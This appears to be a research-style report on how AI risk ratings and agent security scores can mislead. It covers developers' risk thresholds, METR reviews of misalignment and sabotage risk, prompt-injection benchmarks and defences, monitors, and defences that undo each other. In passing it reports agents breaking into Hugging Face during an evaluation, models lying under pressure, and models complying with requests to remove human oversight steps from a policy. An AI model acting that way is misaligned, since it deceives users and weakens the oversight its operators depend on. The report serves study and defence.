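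A developer that finds more risk in its model may have to add safeguards as well as accept a higher risk label. When OpenAI moved to stricter monitoring in 2026, it estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. A company that tests less can avoid such expenses until it learns that its model needs the safeguards.

The effect of weak testing on a model's risk level depends on the standard of proof the developer uses. If the developer assigns a level only after showing that the model has the relevant capability, a poorly tested model stays at a low level. If it assigns the level whenever it can't rule the capability out, a poorly tested model gets a higher level, which better testing can lower. For example, a developer using the second rule might rate a model High whenever its score could be above 60. A model that scores 50, with an uncertainty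 of 15 points either way, would then be rated High. If more tests narrowed the uncertainty to 5 points and the score stayed at 50, the model would no longer be rated High.

Developers have sometimes been cautious when they were unsure of a model's risk level. In October 2024, Anthropic began requiring an affirmative case that a model was well short of each threshold. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections while still determining whether the model needed them. OpenAI began treating its model Astra as possibly Critical on 7 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, because it could not rule that level out. A reader who counted High and Critical labels would rate both companies lower for this caution.

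However, it gets harder to rule out that a model has crossed a risk threshold as models improve. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling this out for its automated AI research threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold. The company therefore has less to gain from concluding that a model is below it.

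Checking safeguards can worsen a rating too. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (a filter that screens for dangerous requests) and retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The rating changed only when Anthropic found the gap. The new rating is more accurate, but a company that never checked would have kept the more favorable one.

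### When a rival's safeguards are weaker

Some frameworks let a developer do less if its competitors do less. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found such provisions, explicit or implied, in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Stein-Perlman found none in xAI's.

OpenAI's clause lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the situation, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. In the notation above, r then depends on the other developer's s as well as the model's level, and can fall when that s falls.

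Whether that is harmful depends on how attackers behave. For example, a developer and its rival might each face 1,000 misuse attempts a year and stop 90% of them, so that 200 succeed in total. The rival then weakens its safeguards and stops only 50%. If attackers don't switch models, 600 attempts succeed. If the first developer responds by lowering its own rate to 55%, the total rises to 950, even though it is still more protective than its rival. But if every attacker moves to the rival's weaker model, 1,000 of the 2,000 attempts succeed whether the first developer stops 90% or 55%.

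OpenAI's conditions allow the change only in something like the latter situation, so the clause is defensible as written, but it is hard to know which situation applies. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities, that rivals may keep safeguards secret, and that watching a model's behaviour may not reveal all of its protections. Some harms also don't move between models. The harm from bad medical advice, for instance, grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. They also worry that small reductions could add up, and that one careless company could cause several others to relax at once. They suggest that no airline could persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

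Meta's February 2025 framework went further by making the comparison part of the risk level's definition. A model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that wouldn't happen without it. A model could therefore stop being critical because another company released an equally dangerous one. This violates the independence requirement from the discussion of formulas.

An older clause in Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. The commitments in its July 2026 policy mostly require more caution instead. If all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and will delay its own models if necessary. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make such an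 argument itself or no longer believes the lead is significant.

Less careful rivals can affect Anthropic's decisions. It may argue that its models add little to the risk that others already create. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) must approve the risk report. But Anthropic promises to state the absolute risk in any case, so its rating shouldn't improve just because a competitor becomes less careful, even if Anthropic becomes more willing to proceed.

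### A low rating that rests on weak models

Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. In October, METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

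METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR said its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

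The formula from earlier shows why it matters whether a low rating comes from low capability or strong safeguards. Suppose a rater gives a low rating to any model with a remaining risk of 10 or less. A model with a capability of 5 is rated low both without safeguards (a remaining risk of 5) and with safeguards that stop 80% of the risk (1). A model with a capability of 50 is also rated low if it has those safeguards (10). But if capability doubles, only the stronger model loses its low rating. The developer of a weak model can also add or remove safeguards without changing the rating.

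Anthropic's policy openly allows this. Its recommendations state that the first safety arguments about misalignment may "rely heavily on capability limitations", with more emphasis on monitoring and evidence of good behaviour as the danger becomes harder to dismiss. A year earlier, METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low, partly because the model's abilities were limited. Models have since become far more capable, so each new argument that the risk is low has needed more support.

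Anthropic's August argument seems to rely more on its assessment of the models than on its safeguards. Its *Risk Report* (2026) treats severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment as very unlikely, and the models as unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm. The overall rating alone does not show this lower confidence in the safeguards.

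METR (2026) also questioned Anthropic's rating for automated research, concluding in May that the company's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low". In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Two people could therefore accept the same rating but disagree about whether the models had reached the point where the company should start to worry.

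### Just under 50%

xAI has set one of the few numerical limits in this field. In its August 2025 framework, it accepted a model for deployment if the model lied less than half the time on MASK, an honesty test from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The test first finds out what a model believes by asking it neutrally, then puts it under pressure to say something else. A lie is an answer that contradicts the belief.

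Grok 4 had a lying rate of 43%, according to its model card. Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, had a rate of 49% when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it didn't. By this measure the newer model was less honest in both modes. Both results still passed, because xAI's limit permits release at any rate below 50% and makes no distinction between rates in that range.

The margin is also smaller than the test's sampling error, which is about three percentage points either way if xAI used the benchmark's 1,000 public questions (1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000)). The true rate could easily have been above the limit. Refusing to answer doesn't count as lying, so a model can lower its rate by becoming more evasive without becoming more honest. Stein-Perlman notes that xAI planned to respond to dishonesty by training or prompting the model to be more honest, so an added instruction might be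 enough for a model just over the limit to pass.

None of this shows that xAI tuned Grok 4.1 to pass, since two results near a limit can happen by chance. The larger problem is that xAI used the limit to manage the risk of losing control of a model, while Stein-Perlman objects that measuring how often a model lies in set situations misses one that schemes subtly. A rate of 5% would be better than 49%, but it still wouldn't rule out subtle scheming.

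### What a Critical rating requires

OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High rather than Critical for cybersecurity, so Astra was the first model to which it applied its rules for Critical models. When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might be Critical, it said it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test what the model could do. Such tests can support or undermine the rating, but the rating measures capability, so even a well-supported Critical rating doesn't show whether the safeguards are good enough.

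Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk even during development. OpenAI must also halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet the Critical standard. In 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI for not having figured out its response to Critical capabilities. So the most serious level had the least detailed requirements, and OpenAI had to work them out with the model already in training.

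OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August of that year the company paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also isolated risky work from the internet. Staff were expected to stop an activity if monitoring reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

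The threshold was only part of the reason. OpenAI also cited a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. But it linked two measures specifically to its finding that Astra might be Critical: monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and the strictest security for all work with the model. Many Astra workloads stopped until they met the new requirements, while others that already met them continued. Whether this was the halt described in the framework depends on whether the new requirements counted as a specified Critical standard, which is unclear from OpenAI's account.

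### Why developers use thresholds anyway

The August measures are good evidence for the main argument in favour of thresholds. Once OpenAI's staff couldn't rule out Critical, the question became what the company had to do next, rather than whether the extra risk justified a delay. On a sliding scale, each new model is only slightly riskier than the last, and someone under commercial pressure can always argue that a slight increase doesn't justify a costly change. A threshold set in advance leaves less room for that argument. It also lets employees and outsiders say that a company has broken a promise, which is difficult if the company promised only to use good judgment.

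Anthropic's first policy defined the safeguards for each capability level in advance and, as GovAI describes, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace, and that nobody can yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin lists the dropped commitment among the company's failings, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle.

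Developers can also change their standards and thresholds. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. The company said that the threats in question didn't require protection against them. Stein-Perlman presumed that Anthropic couldn't have met the old standard. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. Under the July wording, a model that greatly speeds up AI research doesn't cross the threshold if other factors slow progress by as much, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of a runaway acceleration.

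Thresholds still have an advantage, because a company can move one only by changing a text that others can compare with the previous version. Anthropic records such changes in a public changelog, and Stein-Perlman could criticize the exclusion of insiders because it was in the published text. But the published policy stays the same when a company's experts slightly loosen their standard for what counts as "low".

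## Security scores for AI agents

A developer's risk level often stays the same when the developer adds a safeguard. Security scores for agents change more readily, because researchers calculate them from test runs with and without a defence. But several scoring formulas can lower an agent's score when the agent falls for fewer attacks.

Most of these scores concern prompt injection, where an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page.

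### Measuring attacks and usefulness

AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for prompt injection, simulates banking, travel, Slack and office software. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) used AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases to compare defences. The agent first does each task with no attack, and the share it completes is its benign utility. The benchmark then plants an attacker's goal in content that the agent will read during the task, and counts how often the agent carries it out. Researchers often also report utility under attack, which is the share of the user's tasks that the agent still completes in those cases.

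An agent's attack success rate depends on what the benchmark counts as a successful attack. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report a 16.3% attack success rate on Agent Security Bench even with a defence that cleans the text returned by tools. They attribute the remaining successes to tools that the benchmark labels as hostile but that do something harmless. The benchmark counts any use of such a tool as a success for the attacker.

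Averaging over attacks can hide a weakness too. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests robots' AI models with four attack methods and defines a security rate as 1 minus their average success rate. If three methods never work and the fourth always does, the security rate is 75%, although anyone who knows the fourth method can succeed every time.

Researchers combine security with utility because, if they measured only attack success, an agent that refuses every request would get a perfect score. Such an agent can't be tricked into a payment, but it is also useless for legitimate tasks such as paying the rent. Yeke and colleagues criticize earlier work on robots for measuring blocked attacks and neglecting whether the robot could still follow safe commands.

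### Four formulas

The simplest combination is Net Resilient Performance, the score from the travel-agent example. Hempel and colleagues use it as their main measure:

benign utility × (1 − attack success rate)

Another option is the harmonic mean, which machine-learning researchers know as the F1 score when it combines precision and recall. With U for benign utility and S for 1 minus the attack success rate, it is

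2 × U × S ÷ (U + S)

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, study tools that behave well while an agent tries them out and turn harmful on the final call. The defence has to accept or reject that call. Their score, GuardedJoint, starts at 100 and subtracts a penalty for each kind of mistake:

max(0, 100 − (ρ + ½) × malicious calls accepted − 1.5 × normal calls rejected)

Both error rates are percentages. The parameter ρ sets how much worse it is to accept a malicious call. Its default value of 1.5 makes the first penalty 2 points per percentage point.

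The fourth formula, the Safe Agency Score, comes from Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*. Their attacks arrive gradually. A simulated office worker asks an agent for ordinary edits to files, then for a dangerous one, such as removing the human approval step from a policy on releasing AI models. The score is

benign success rate × max(0, benign change rate − unsafe change rate)

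The benign success rate is the share of harmless requests that the agent completes correctly. The two change rates measure how often the agent alters a file after a harmless request and how often it leaves a file in the unsafe state after a dangerous one.

### Fewer attacks, lower score

AgentDyn's open-ended tasks show how the first two formulas can go wrong. With GPT-4o as the agent and no defence, benign utility is 53.3% and the attack success rate is 37.8%. A hypothetical defence could halve the attack success rate but cut utility to 40%. The harmonic means were calculated for this report.

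| | Benign utility | Attack success rate | Net Resilient Performance | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 53.3% | 37.8% | 33.2 | 0.574 |
| With the defence | 40.0% | 18.9% | 32.4 | 0.536 |

Both formulas rank the defended agent lower, but only narrowly. Its 40% is 24 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks, and one more completed task would raise its product to 33.8 and put it ahead. Under the harmonic mean, it would need three more tasks rather than one.

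Real defences produce much larger drops. The table lists every case in Hempel and colleagues' results where a defence cut attack success but scored below the undefended baseline. (They took the AgentDyn figures for these defences from that benchmark's own paper.)

| Benchmark and agent | Defence | Benign utility | Attack success rate | Net Resilient Performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 33.2 |
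| | Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 6.6 |
| | PI detector | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | None | 82.7% | 47.0% | 43.8 |
| | CaMeL | 38.0% | 0.2% | 37.9 |
| | PI detector | 40.1% | 9.5% | 36.3 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-35B | None | 87.0% | 28.3% | 62.4 |
| | PI detector | 50.5% | 2.9% | 49.0 |
| | CaMeL | 40.4% | 0.4% | 40.2 |
| AgentDojo, Llama-3.3-70B | None | 29.8% | 32.3% | 20.2 |
| | PI detector | 20.1% | 4.0% | 19.3 |

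The PI detector is a separate model that checks tool outputs for injected instructions. Progent limits the agent's actions using rules that a language model derives from the task. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and runs it under rules that restrict where data may flow.

A fourth defence, Spotlighting, marks outside text as data. It also scored below the baseline on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 and Qwen, and the lower scores were justified because attack success rose and utility fell. On AutoDojo, where the attacker adapts to the defence, Spotlighting cut attack success from 52.4% to 46.8% and utility from 66.7% to 59.6%, which left the score unchanged at 31.7.

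The AgentDyn results are hard to object to. Progent left the agent able to do four of 60 tasks, and the detector left it able to do none. CaMeL's results on AgentDojo are harder to judge. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from nearly half to almost zero, and the agent could still do more than a third of its work, which some organizations would gladly accept.

Kairos, the defence that Hempel and colleagues built, is a monitor that sits between the agent and the outside world. Written rules settle most actions, and the monitor holds doubtful ones until a second model has judged them. Kairos scores above every undefended agent in their tests. On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, it kept utility at 85.1% and cut attack success to 2.7%, for a score of 82.8. A strict version that refuses every doubtful action stopped attacks about as well, but utility fell to 42.7%. Since the score can't exceed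 utility, the strict version would score at most 42.7, below the undefended agent's 43.8.

This comparison is also the best argument for the formula. A team that looked only at attack success would have had no reason to build the second stage, which doubled the agent's usefulness with no measurable loss of security.

### A stricter test for safer models

Some algebra shows how much utility a defence may cost before the product falls. If a defence lowers the attack success rate from A to B, it can give up at most this fraction of the agent's utility:

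(A − B) ÷ (1 − B)

On AgentDyn, a defence that halves attack success from 37.8% to 18.9% can lose up to 23% of utility without lowering the score. The hypothetical defence lost 25%. A perfect defence has B = 0, so the largest fraction it can lose is A. For an agent that already resists 98% of attacks, that is 2% of its utility, or less than two tasks on AgentDojo.

So the same defence can pass or fail depending on how well the agent resists attacks without it. The PI detector did about equally well in two studies on AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured 41.5% utility and 8.0% attack success with GPT-4o, and Hempel and colleagues measured 40.1% and 9.5% with GPT-4.1. The products are 38.2 and 36.3. But undefended GPT-4o fell for 57.7% of attacks and scores 35.1, so the detector beats it, while undefended GPT-4.1 fell for 47.0% and scores 43.8, so the detector loses. (The GPT-4o scores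 are this report's calculations.)

This may be the right behaviour, since a defence has fewer attacks left to stop when the model already resists most of them. It is wrong if the few remaining attacks are the damaging ones, because the formula weights all successful attacks equally.

Adding a second layer of defence can also lower the score. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a Sanitizer, which removes suspicious instructions from what tools return, and a Minimizer, which strips unnecessary private data from what the agent sends to tools. The Sanitizer alone stopped every AgentDojo attack and kept utility at 74.1%. Adding the Minimizer left attack success at zero but cut utility to 58.4%, so the product of security and utility fell from 74.1 to 58.4. No second layer could have improved measured security, because the Sanitizer had already reduced attack success to zero.

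The Minimizer might still be worth having. On its own, it cut attack success from 57.7% to 18.2%, mainly by stopping attempts to steal data, so it could catch some thefts that get past the Sanitizer. The researchers say the benchmark's attacks are weak, and they built stronger ones. A score based on weak attacks will usually show a backup defense's drawbacks but none of its benefit.

The product also leaves out utility under attack. On AgentDyn, Kairos reduced benign utility only from 53.3% to 51.7%, but it reduced utility under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps of a task often depended on actions that the monitor was holding. Its score of 50.8 reflects the first loss but not the second, which is more than ten times as large and probably matters more for an agent that works in a hostile environment.

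### When every bad score is zero

GuardedJoint and the Safe Agency Score both have a floor at zero, which creates flat regions. Suppose ρ is 1 and an agent's defence never rejects a normal call. GuardedJoint is then 100 minus 1.5 times the percentage of malicious calls accepted. Without the floor, an agent that accepts 95% of malicious calls would get −42.5 and one that accepts 70% would get −5, but both receive 0. The score rises above 0 only when the agent accepts fewer than two in three malicious calls, or fewer than half at the default ρ of 1.5.

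In Yan and colleagues' own results, a simple classifier accepted 43.8% of malicious calls and rejected 36.3% of normal ones, while a defence called ToolShield accepted every call. Both scored 0.0, but without the floor they would have scored about −42 and −100.

The floor also hid a large improvement in a test that varied how many times a GPT-5.4 judge could see a tool in action before deciding. After one or two trial calls, the judge accepted every malicious call. After three, it blocked 56.5% of them and wrongly rejected 29.4% of normal calls. Without the floor, the score would have risen from −100 to −31, but the published score stayed at zero. It became positive at four trial calls and reached 38.2 at six.

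The floor can also distort scores when they are averaged. Yan and colleagues split their episodes into five test groups, score each group and report the mean. One version of their own defence, built on the model CWM-32B, accepted 5.2% of malicious calls overall and rejected 40.4% of normal ones. Those overall rates give a score of 29.0, but the published mean is 39.0, probably because the floor raised negative scores in the worst groups to zero before the averaging. If so, a defence that fails badly on some groups and does well on others can outscore one that is mediocre on all of them, even when their overall error rates are the same.

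The undefended baseline accepts every call and scores 0 on GuardedJoint, the lowest possible score, so no defence can score below it. Defences that would otherwise have scored lower than the baseline tie with it instead.

The Safe Agency Score is zero whenever an agent is at least as likely to make a dangerous change as a harmless one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored zero because it altered files for 88.3% of harmless requests and made the unsafe change for 92.9% of dangerous ones. If a safeguard stopped seven of the 145 attacks that succeeded against the model, its score would still be zero.

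The floor hides every difference between models in the loss of control category, which covers requests to weaken human oversight of AI systems, like the one about the approval step. Six of the nine models complied every time, Devstral 2512 in 90% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 80% and Kimi K2.6 in 70%. All nine have a Safe Agency Score of 0.

Above the floor, the score can fall when security improves or rise when it worsens. Bisconti and colleagues ran some models in other companies' agent software as well as in the software made by the model's own developer. With OpenAI's Codex software, GPT-5.3 Codex's attack success rate dropped from 23.1% to 3.8%, and its Safe Agency Score fell from 68.5% to 0.6%. The agent had almost stopped changing files, even for harmless requests, so the low score is reasonable if it describes how useful the agent is.

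For Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, the attack success rate rose from 20.5% to 24.4%, yet the Safe Agency Score also rose, from 45.2% to 46.6%, because the agent made more harmless changes. The increase in successful attacks is about six cases out of 156, which could be chance. But the score would rise in the same way if the increase were real, because an extra point of harmless activity cancels a point of unsafe activity.

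### Pass, Caution or Risky

*Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes SkillTester, which rates skills. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an agent a new ability. SkillTester runs three groups of security tests, covering abnormal behaviour, staying within permissions, and protecting sensitive data, and averages the three pass rates to get a security score. A score of 100 is labelled Pass, a score from 80 to just under 100 is labelled Caution, and anything lower is labelled Risky.

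A skill that passes 20% of the tests in each group is rated Risky. If its developer fixes most of the problems and it passes 75%, it is still rated Risky. At 80% it is rated Caution, and it keeps that label until it passes every test.

Averaging lets high scores in some groups offset a low score in another, and the label doesn't show this. A skill that passes every test in the first two groups but only 40% of those on sensitive data averages 80 and is labeled Caution, while a skill that passes 79% in all three groups is labeled Risky. Most people installing a skill that handles their passwords would prefer the second.

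SkillTester prints the number beside the label, so readers can see partial gains. It also scores security separately from utility, which it measures by comparing the agent with and without the skill. A task scores 100 if the agent succeeds only with the skill. If the agent succeeds both ways, the task scores 50 when the skill makes no difference to the time or text used, and less when the skill makes the agent slower or uses more text.

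If a developer adds a check that doubles the time and text a skill needs for such a task, the task's score falls from 50 to 35. In a combined score, that loss could outweigh the security gain. SkillTester reports utility and security separately, so users can see that one fell and the other rose, and decide whether the trade suits them.

### Charged for restoring

CAGE Challenge 4 tests AI agents that defend a simulated company network against a scripted intruder. The score starts at zero and loses points when simulated staff can't work, when services are unreachable and when the intruder does damage. It also loses one point for each request to Restore a machine (wipe it and reinstall it from a clean copy). The challenge's published reward tables don't list this penalty.

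*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, a November 2026 audit by Rice, Park and Kwasinski, compared a simple rule with KEEP, one of the two standard defenders on the CAGE 4 benchmark. The rule orders a Restore wherever the intruder is present and otherwise lets KEEP act. With the rule, 65.2% of Restores hit a machine that the intruder held, against 45.6% for KEEP alone. The rule also recovered more, but it scored 333 points lower than KEEP alone.

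This happens because the simulator deducts the point even for requests it discards. A Restore takes five steps, and if a new request arrives while an agent is still working on the last one, the simulator discards the new one without an error message. The rule sent about 402 requests in each run, and only about 74 took effect. When Rice and colleagues had the rule send requests only to idle agents, the agents carried out exactly the same actions as before in all 100 runs.

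| | Requests at any time | Requests to idle agents only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests per run | 401.8 | 74.3 |
| Gain over KEEP before Restore charges | +31.4 | +31.4 |
| Extra Restore charges | −364.4 | −36.9 |
| Difference from KEEP's score | −333.0 | −5.5 |

The last difference, −5.5, is too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between the columns is much larger, with two defenders scoring 327 points apart even though they took the same actions on the same networks.

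A charge for a Restore that runs is easier to justify, because the machine is out of use while it happens. The charge for an order that the simulator ignores doesn't reflect any harm to the network, and it can lower the score even when a change helps the network. When Rice and colleagues added a similar rule, with a minimum gap between requests, to the other standard defender, H-MARL, the network did better by 21.7 points before charges. But the extra charges came to 46.0 points, so the score fell by 24.3.

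These reversals come from the audit's own experiments, and nobody has found one on the challenge's leaderboard. KEEP and H-MARL both check whether an agent is busy, so they aren't penalized for discarded orders. The rule sees the true state of the network, which a real defender couldn't, and Rice and colleagues offer it only as a control. They make no claim about simulators that don't share this one's control code. The precision figures also depend on how a correct Restore is defined. If a Restore counts as correct whenever an alert had flagged the machine, KEEP's precision rises from 45.6% to 71.6%.

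The ordinary penalty for restoring a machine still affects how people should read the published scores, because it makes up 41.4% of the points KEEP loses and 40.3 of the 50.9 points between KEEP and H-MARL. Most of the gap between the two standard defenders therefore comes from how often they restore machines.

### Should a useless agent come last?

Designers of combined scores have a good reply to most of these complaints. If defences were ranked on attack success alone, one that makes an agent useless would rank first, which it shouldn't. Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that a defence that reduces utility makes an agent impractical to deploy. Bisconti and colleagues say that a system that does nothing is safe "only in a trivial sense". Users also tend to switch off protection that gets in their way, and it then stops no attacks.

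The reply shows that a useless agent should rank below one with a good defence. But Net Resilient Performance also ranks the useless agent below an undefended one, which the reply doesn't justify. That ranking is right only if a hijacked agent is better than no agent.

The travel-booking company from the start of this report provides a test of this. It gets 1,000 tasks and 100 attacks a month, and loses $10 for each failed task and $1,000 for each successful attack. The table applies these invented losses to the AgentDyn figures for GPT-4o, to the hypothetical defence, and to an agent that does nothing.

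| Agent | Net Resilient Performance | Monthly loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kairos | 50.8 | $6,530 |
| Does nothing | 0.0 | $10,000 |
| Progent | 6.6 | $11,030 |
| Hypothetical defence | 32.4 | $24,900 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 43.6 | $34,870 |
| Undefended | 33.2 | $42,470 |

Kairos comes first on both measures, so the idle agent doesn't win even when attacks are expensive. But the undefended agent is now last, and the company would do better to switch it off. The hypothetical defence, which the product ranked just below the undefended agent, saves more than $17,000 a month. The order depends on the prices, and the undefended agent would beat the idle one if a successful attack cost less than about $141.

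The product includes no such penalty, because a successful attack can at worst reduce the score to zero, and so can refusing to work. The other three formulas have the same limit. An agent that ignores every request and an agent that obeys every attacker both score 0 on all four.

### Security or overall value

The formulas mislead mainly when readers mistake a measure of overall value for a measure of security. Security is how hard an agent is to attack, so a defence that halves the attack success rate improves security even if it makes the agent worse in other ways. Overall value is what the agent is worth to someone after accounting for its failures and costs. A partial safeguard can reduce that value, and a value score should then fall.

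Hempel and colleagues present Net Resilient Performance as a measure of the trade-off between security and utility, so it is a measure of value. They report attack success and benign utility alongside it, and for most comparisons they also report utility under attack. But a reader could easily take "resilient" in the name to mean hard to attack.

Yan and colleagues are more explicit, calling GuardedJoint a cost-sensitive score and describing the default ρ as an assumption about deployment costs that won't hold everywhere. When they vary ρ from 0.5 to 3.0, the Mistral-7B version of their defence always ranks first, but some of the others change places at 3.0. A company with different costs can at least see where to enter its own value for ρ, although the formula fixes the penalty for rejecting normal calls.

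Bisconti and colleagues use attack success to measure vulnerability directly and the Safe Agency Score to measure whether an agent is useful and selective. The fewest attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.3 Codex has the highest Safe Agency Score, with Haiku third. Someone who reads only the Safe Agency Score ranking, and relies on the word "safe" in its name, would probably pick the wrong model for a job where a single unsafe edit would do serious harm.

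SkillTester and RoboJailBench claim to measure security and utility separately, and publish a figure for each. Their security figures have the faults of averages and cut-offs, but a safeguard can't lower them by making an agent slower or less helpful.

CAGE Challenge 4 ranks defenders by average score per run. The score measures value, and it includes a penalty for restoring machines, which is missing from the challenge's published tables. Rice and colleagues found that people nevertheless read the scores as measures of what a defender does. They want the penalty added to the tables and applied only to orders that the simulator accepts. With both changes, the rule would have scored about the same as KEEP.

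## When a partial safeguard does increase risk

Most of the falling scores described so far came from lost usefulness or a fault in the formula. But a partial safeguard can also leave people less safe than they were without it, and the safety rating should fall when that happens.

### When one defence undoes another

Developers often retrain a model after release, for example to make it forget someone's personal data. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second defence added by retraining weakens the first. The study used six fairly small open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and six defences. Two of the defences train a model to handle harmful requests safely, two make it forget chosen information, and two reduce its preference for stereotypes.

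The researchers applied every ordered pair of defences that target different risks, which gave 24 sequences per model and 144 in all. They measured safety risk as the share of 404 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. For privacy, they taught each model facts about invented authors and checked how much it could still reproduce. For fairness, they measured how far its choices between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences were from an even split. They then calculated how much of the first defence's benefit the second one reversed:

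regression rate = (risk after both − risk after the first) ÷ (risk before either − risk after the first)

A rate of 0 means the first defence kept its full benefit, and a rate of 1 means it lost all of it. A negative rate means the second defence reduced the first risk further.

For example, with no defence, the smaller Gemma model gave harmful answers to 56.9% of the prompts, and safety training reduced this to 40.5%. Debiasing then cut the model's fairness risk from 0.21 to 0.03 but raised the rate of harmful answers to 53.6%. This reversed 13.0 of the 16.3 percentage points gained from safety training, a regression rate of 0.80. That was the highest rate in the study, so no second defence brought the first risk all the way back to its undefended level.

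In 57 of the 144 sequences, the second defence reduced the risk it targeted while the risk targeted by the first defence rose. This happened in 30 of the 48 sequences that began with a fairness defence, compared with 18 of 48 for safety and nine of 48 for privacy. One method of safety training undid 19% to 72% of the earlier debiasing in all twelve sequences where it came second. The effects of other pairs varied with the model or the order of the defences. Meng and colleagues trained each sequence only once, so a repeat could produce a different count.

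The researchers' explanation is that the second defence can reverse changes inside the model that the first one relies on. In 11 selected sequences, they found a direction in the model's internal activity linked to the first risk and tracked how each defence moved the model along it. The two defences pushed in opposite directions in all eight sequences where protection weakened, and in the same direction in the other three. The size of the push poorly predicted how much protection was lost, but an experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers penalised opposing pushes during the second round of training, the loss disappeared in all six sequences they tried, and the second defence kept at least 97% of its benefit, to the nearest percent.

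Their published scores also include a worse result that the regression rate misses. On the same Gemma model, one privacy defence cut privacy risk from 0.98 to 0.03 but raised the share of harmful answers from 56.9% to 80.8%. Later safety training lowered that share only to 60.8%, so the model with both defences gave harmful answers more often than the model with neither. The regression rate for this pair is 0 because it tracks only the risk that the first defence targeted, and the privacy protection survived. This comparison was made for this report and rests on a single training run. A scorecard that counts defences would credit the model with two instead of correctly marking it down for giving more harmful answers.

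### The doomed climber

Tests like these measure a model as it is now. A philosophical argument holds that a safeguard can work today and still make the eventual outcome worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it could turn a few broken bones into a death. The argument about AI has the same structure:

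1. An AI safety failure will happen. (They suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Adding safeguards raises the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

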